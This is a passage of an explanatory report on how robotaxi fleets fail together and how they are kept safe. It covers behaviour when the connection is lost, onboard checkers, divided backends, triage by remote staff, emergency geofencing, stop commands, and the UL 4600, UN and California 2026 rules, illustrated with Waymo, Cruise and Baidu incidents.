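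For a single operator, keeping some cars on the previous release is cheap and probably worth doing, unless the new release fixes a dangerous fault. A second complete driving system would be very hard to justify, because the major companies have each spent billions on one. A city can get much of the same protection by having two or more operators whose systems come from separate developers. The fleets would still be exposed to failures outside their driving software, such as the loss of a shared mobile network.

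## How can vehicles stay safe when something they share has failed?

A mobile network outage can affect two fleets even if their driving systems were developed separately, and testing software before release cannot prevent a power cut. Engineers therefore also plan what each car does after a shared part fails and how to limit the number of cars affected. Each of the main measures limits the effects of some failures but not others.

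| Measure | Failure it contains | Failure it does not contain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the traffic lane without a connection | Loss of the backend or mobile network | A driving fault that makes pulling over unsafe |
| Independent onboard checker | A dangerous path from the main network | An object that neither of them detects |
| Backup power, computers and networks | One broken part or lost link | A software fault in both copies |
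| Divided backend | An outage or intrusion in one part | A fault in software that every part uses |
| Ranked requests and group permission | A sudden surge in requests for help | Loss of the link to remote staff |
| Limits on entering a blocked area | Growth of an existing jam | Cars already stuck in it |
| Controls for emergency crews | One car in the way of a crew | Hundreds of stranded cars |

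### Leaving the lane without a connection

A car can detect a lost connection when regular signals from the backend stop arriving. It can still drive, so it can stop at once, park at the nearest suitable place or finish its trip.

Suppose 1,000 cars lose their connection at the same moment, and each meets a situation it cannot handle without help every 40 minutes of driving on average. The chance that a car gets stuck within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/40). If every car stops immediately, all 1,000 are left in traffic lanes. If each needs two minutes to find a place to park, about 49 get stuck on the way. If each tries to finish a trip with 15 minutes left, about 313 do. Parking early leaves the fewest cars stuck in traffic, but passengers don't reach their destinations.

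The cars also need somewhere to park. At six metres each, 1,000 cars take up six kilometres of kerb. They could probably find that much space across a whole city, but not around a stadium after a match. On an elevated road with no hard shoulder, a car has to reach the next exit, so it must be able to drive for several minutes without help.

Pulling over is sometimes the wrong response. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, and its software did not detect her underneath. According to Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, it then dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Eight months later, a Waymo car that had hit a metal barrier also tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. A car that has only lost its connection should leave the lane, but a car that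 may have hit someone should stay where it is. The software has to tell these cases apart, and because every car in the fleet runs the same software, a mistake in how it does this would affect them all.

### A second check on the driving network

An onboard checker tests each path that the main network proposes against simple rules. Waymo's validation layer, which can block a proposed path, is one example. A rule might require that the car could still stop before reaching the nearest object. At 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour), a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. If the path breaks the rule, the car follows a backup path instead. Engineers can test a short rule like this much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

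How well a checker protects a vehicle depends on how much it shares with the network it checks. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path in one situation out of 100,000, and the checker misses 1 percent of these paths. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million situations. But suppose both systems use the same software to interpret the sensors, and half of the dangerous paths occur because that software did not detect an object. The checker then misses every path in that half, and a dangerous path gets through about once in 200,000 situations, or about 50 times as often.

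Engineers can reduce this overlap by giving the checker its own way of detecting obstacles, for example directly from the lidar measurements. But they can still forget the same traffic rule in both the driving system and the checker. A checker could not have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses unless someone had given it a rule about school buses.

A faulty check can also cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Only three vehicles had the fault, but if 3,000 cars had used the same check, all of them would have shared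 it. A check that detects an error therefore needs to trigger a safe action, because switching off the driving system leaves nobody driving.

### Backup power, computers and networks

A backup power supply, computer and set of brakes can let a car reach the roadside after one of the main ones fails. The backup computer is more useful if it runs a simpler, separately written program that only pulls the car over, since that program is less likely to contain the same mistake as the main one.

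A car can connect through two mobile operators. This helps if one operator's network fails, but a blackout may turn off the masts of both. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for tests on public roads, requires companies that test without a driver to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and to describe what the car can do if the link fails.

Cars stuck in a long jam can run out of charge, as some of Waymo's did on 4 July 2026. If a stationary car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, a reserve of 10 kilowatt-hours lasts five hours. Keeping that reserve costs the operator money every day, because each car has to return to the charger sooner.

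### Dividing the backend

An operator can limit an outage by running several separate backends, each serving only some of the cars. Vivek and colleagues estimated the benefit for all the internet-connected vehicles in a city. If 20 separate networks each served 5 percent of the vehicles, losing any one network would have less than a 10 percent chance of fragmenting the city, compared with more than 40 percent for losing one large carmaker's vehicles at rush hour. An attacker would have to break into several of the 20 networks at once to have the same effect.

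Like the rest of the Manhattan model, the estimate assumes that cars stop at random points. Today's robotaxi fleets are far too small to fragment a city, so the practical benefit of dividing their backend is that fewer streets close and more cars keep working.

That benefit depends on how the operator divides the cars. Suppose 1,200 cars in San Francisco are split into 20 groups of 60, each with its own backend. If each group is spread across the city and one backend fails, the streets have one stopped car for every 58 lane-kilometres. If each group serves one district, all 60 cars stop in a twentieth of the city, and the streets there are as badly affected as if the whole fleet had stopped. Spreading each group across the city is therefore better against outages, but keeping each group in one district is better against an intruder who wants to gather cars in one place, because the intruder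 can reach only the cars already nearby.

The backends have to be separate in practice, because twenty that use the same login system, rent computers in the same building or receive the same update at the same moment can all fail together. Running twenty backends also gives the operator more to maintain. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one fails.

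### Helping many cars at once

In the earlier blackout example, 1,000 cars overwhelmed 12 remote staff because each car sent a help request at every difficult junction. The operator can hire more staff, but it can also change how they work.

One change is to answer the most urgent requests first. Suppose 60 cars are waiting for one staff member, who needs 30 seconds for each, and six of them are blocking ambulances or buses. If the staff member takes the requests in random order, those six wait an average of about 15 minutes to have their requests resolved. If the six go first, the average falls to under two minutes. To rank the requests, the system needs data on which car is at the front of a line and what is behind it, and the cars' cameras can supply much of this.

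Staff can also give permission to a group of cars at once. They can confirm once that the traffic lights in a district are out and tell all the cars there to treat the junctions as four-way stops, instead of confirming each junction for each car. In the blackout example, this could replace thousands of requests an hour. But a single wrong answer would reach every car in the group. The operator can limit the damage by specifying which junctions the permission covers, letting it expire after a few minutes and having each car check whether crossing traffic has stopped.

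Neither change helps if the staff are cut off. Missy Cummings, the former federal adviser, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A second centre in another region, with its own power and network, would protect against the loss of a building, but it would not shorten the queue unless its staff were free to help. An earthquake in California would not directly affect staff abroad, but they would still need a working link to the cars.

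### Keeping other cars away

An operator can also stop a jam from growing by counting the stopped cars on each street and sending no more cars to streets where they are piling up. The sooner it does this, the fewer cars get stuck. If two cars a minute drive into a blocked area, four will have joined the jam after two minutes and 110 after 55 minutes, which is how long Waymo took to suspend its rides after requests surged in December 2025.

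In California, police, fire crews and other emergency officials can send an operator an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that its cars must leave or avoid. A limit set in 2026 gives the operator two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The limit does not cover how long the cars take to leave, and a car that is boxed in or offline can't comply. A simple onboard rule would fill part of this gap. For example, a car that sees two stopped cars from its own fleet ahead could turn away without waiting for an instruction.

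Barring robotaxis from an emergency area can make it harder to evacuate people. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), no more autonomous vehicles may enter a restricted area until the incident ends. In a wildfire, people inside the area who don't own a car may be relying on a robotaxi to get out. Smith and Wansley would let emergency officials control where robotaxis go during an evacuation, with residents riding free and the companies paid from public funds. This would help people evacuate, but it would also create another channel for controlling the entire fleet, and that channel would need the same protection as the backend.

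### Letting emergency crews move a car

Manual controls let a firefighter move a stopped car without the backend, the mobile network or anyone at the operator. This makes them the most dependable measure for a single car in front of a fire station, but they work poorly in a mass stoppage. If one crew needs five minutes to move each car, clearing 60 cars takes five hours, during a disaster when the crew has other work to do.

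Under the California DMV's testing rules, an override system must let police and firefighters stop or move the car, but this applies only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped" with one. In other cars, emergency crews depend on remote staff, who must be able to immobilise the car, move it as directed or let an official move it. If one override code works on every car, a single leak exposes them all. Separate codes for each car avoid this, but crews then need a way to get the right code when the network is down.

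### Should one command be able to stop every car?

Traffic can usually get around one stopped car, but perhaps not around hundreds. An operator that finds a dangerous fault in its driving software has to weigh the crashes that stopping the fleet would prevent against the traffic it would block.

Suppose 1,000 cars, each averaging 10 miles an hour, have a fault that causes one serious crash per 10,000 miles. The fleet then has about one crash an hour. If the operator tells every car to park and each takes five minutes, the expected number of crashes in that time is about 0.08. Stopping the cars where they are would avoid this risk, but it would leave up to 1,000 obstacles in the road. If the fault instead caused a crash every 10 miles, the cars would have about 83 crashes in those five minutes, and an immediate stop would be better.

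Parking also relies on the faulty software, which is another reason to have a separate program that can pull the car over.

Every car also shares the stop command. An attacker who gained access to it could immobilise the fleet with one message, and an employee could send it by mistake. An operator can require two people to approve it, apply it to one city at a time, and offer milder versions, such as refusing new trips. Each safeguard causes some delay. During a ten-minute wait for a second approval, the milder fault in the example would cause about 0.17 crashes and the severe one about 167.

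Designers also have to decide what a car should do when it loses contact with the backend. If it drives on until it receives a stop command, an outage or an attacker can block that command. If it needs constant permission to drive, any backend failure stops the fleet, just as the attack on Intoxalock's servers kept people's cars from starting. A reasonable compromise is for a car to park and wait after several minutes without contact. Short outages then don't stop any cars, and longer ones leave cars parked instead of blocking lanes.

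### What changed after San Francisco and Wuhan

After the December 2025 blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they would cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. This works much like a group permission, because the car no longer has to confirm each junction as if it were an isolated fault. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 people had taken by then. By the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, it had added an alert for surges in requests and a triage system.

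These changes directly address the cause of the December backlog. They would help less in an earthquake that also cut the mobile network and covered roads with debris. The warning might not reach the cars, and they would have to deal with the debris as well as failed traffic lights. Waymo's announcement included no figures that would let outsiders judge how much better the fleet would now cope.

Even less is known about Wuhan. By September 2026, Baidu had not disclosed its changes. The Chinese authorities ended their review and permit freeze without publishing any technical requirements, such as requiring vehicles to be able to leave a ring road without a connection.

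### UL 4600 and the UN regulation

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It was first published in 2020, and its third edition came out in 2023. Koopman was its main technical author. A developer following it must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The standard lists many hazards and other topics that the argument must address, and an independent assessor reviews the case. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular tests. An assessor could object that a company had ignored fleet-wide failures, but the standard does not specify how many cars may stop together.

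In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect there only after the government writes it into national law.

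The new global rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and report on performance after release. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts depended more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

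When the forum adopted the rules, UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. The guidance on how to apply them was still a draft, due to go before a working group in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, described the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework.

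Comparing a vehicle with a competent human driver is a sensible way to judge that one vehicle, but it does little to limit joint failures. A competent driver might also wait at a confusing junction, but no driver waits at 800 junctions at once, so there is no human equivalent to compare a fleet with. Monitoring could reveal a joint failure only after it had happened.

### California's 2026 rules

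California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). The rules are more specific about emergencies than UL 4600 or the UN texts. They set a two-minute limit for geofencing and a 30-second limit for answering first responders who call by telephone or use a voice link at the car.

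California DMV's testing rules do not set a minimum number of remote staff or a maximum time a car can wait for a response. They do require a company to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many people must be available. The company must also train staff for each type of request and report the average and maximum delay in communication with the cars. A company could plan for the number of requests on a normal day, describe that plan accurately, and still have far too few people during a blackout.

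California defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, but it does not require the car to leave the traffic lane. Companies do have to explain how their cars reach this condition when the network fails, so the department can question a plan that would leave cars in traffic.

Under the rules, companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. Regulators previously learned of such events mainly from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly. However, a stop counts only if the car was in a traffic lane and somebody had to retrieve it or drive it away. At most about 62 of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the December blackout would have counted, so these reports alone would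 have made the event look small.

The department's new powers may prove more useful than the reports. Before 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet. It can now order a company to run fewer cars in part of a city, shorten its hours, or avoid certain roads and weather, and it can do so immediately if there is an "imminent hazard". It used that phrase when it barred Waymo from freeways in November. Reducing the number of cars in a district is one of the few measures that limit every kind of joint failure there, including unforeseen ones.

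### Would any of these rules require proof for a whole fleet?

None of the three sets a test that a whole fleet must pass. California comes closest, because it requires a company's safety case to explain how the company tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations or dry runs. But California does not specify how severe the simulated emergency must be or what result is good enough. The description "may include" the expected size of the fleet, among other details.

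Koopman wants regulators to go further. He called the blackout failure "entirely foreseeable" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025) and told the Cyprus Mail that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He and Cummings want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. This makes sense because the help available per car can fall as a fleet grows, even if the cars do not change. The threshold should probably apply to each city separately, since 1,000 cars in San Francisco can obstruct an ambulance there more easily than 1,000 cars spread across ten cities.

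Smith and Wansley propose auditing companies by making them take part in simulated emergencies. The exercises would cover flooded or blocked roads, lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff, and officers directing traffic by hand at hundreds of junctions. Waymo's November 2026 recall over hand signals suggests that officers directing traffic deserve particular attention in these exercises.

An operator could gather some of the proof on real streets by cutting the connection to a sample of cars without warning and counting how many leave the traffic lane. If 59 cars in varied and representative places all succeeded, the operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent would fail under similar conditions. But in a fleet of 1,000, 5 percent is 50 cars in traffic. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 successes with no failures.

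Testing a sample of cars also cannot show whether there is enough parking or staff for the whole fleet. To test staffing, the operator could replay recorded requests at the rate its whole fleet would send them in a blackout, and an inspector could measure how long the requests waited. This would be far cheaper than stopping 1,000 real cars. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem in San Francisco before it happened, if someone had thought to simulate a citywide blackout.

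Regulators could use one company's failures to decide which emergencies other companies should simulate. Bauranov, a consultant who previously researched aviation safety, wants the United States to treat robotaxi failures as it treats hazards in aircraft. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, authorities required airline pilots around the world to train for high-altitude stalls, and other manufacturers tested their own speed sensors for icing. Under his proposal, when one company's cars behaved dangerously, NHTSA could order every operator to test for the same behaviour and prove by a deadline that its own fleet was safe. Companies would have to report near misses, system shutdowns and remote takeovers as well as crashes, and independent investigators would publish analyses of the most serious events.

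Bauranov credits this kind of learning with much of aviation's progress, although better engines, radar and navigation also made flying safer. His comparison is also weak in practice because, by his own figures, Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides, so other American companies have few failures to share with it yet. NHTSA would also need people to do the work, and it lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

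The proposal still suits joint failures well, because they are rare in any one fleet and the company that suffers one has reasons to keep the details private. It would also preserve the differences between driving systems, since the agency would define the dangerous behaviour and leave each company to write its own fix. With these powers, NHTSA could have responded to the reports from Wuhan by ordering every American operator to show that its cars leave a fast road when they lose their connection. The agency would not have had to wait for Baidu to explain why the cars in Wuhan had stopped.
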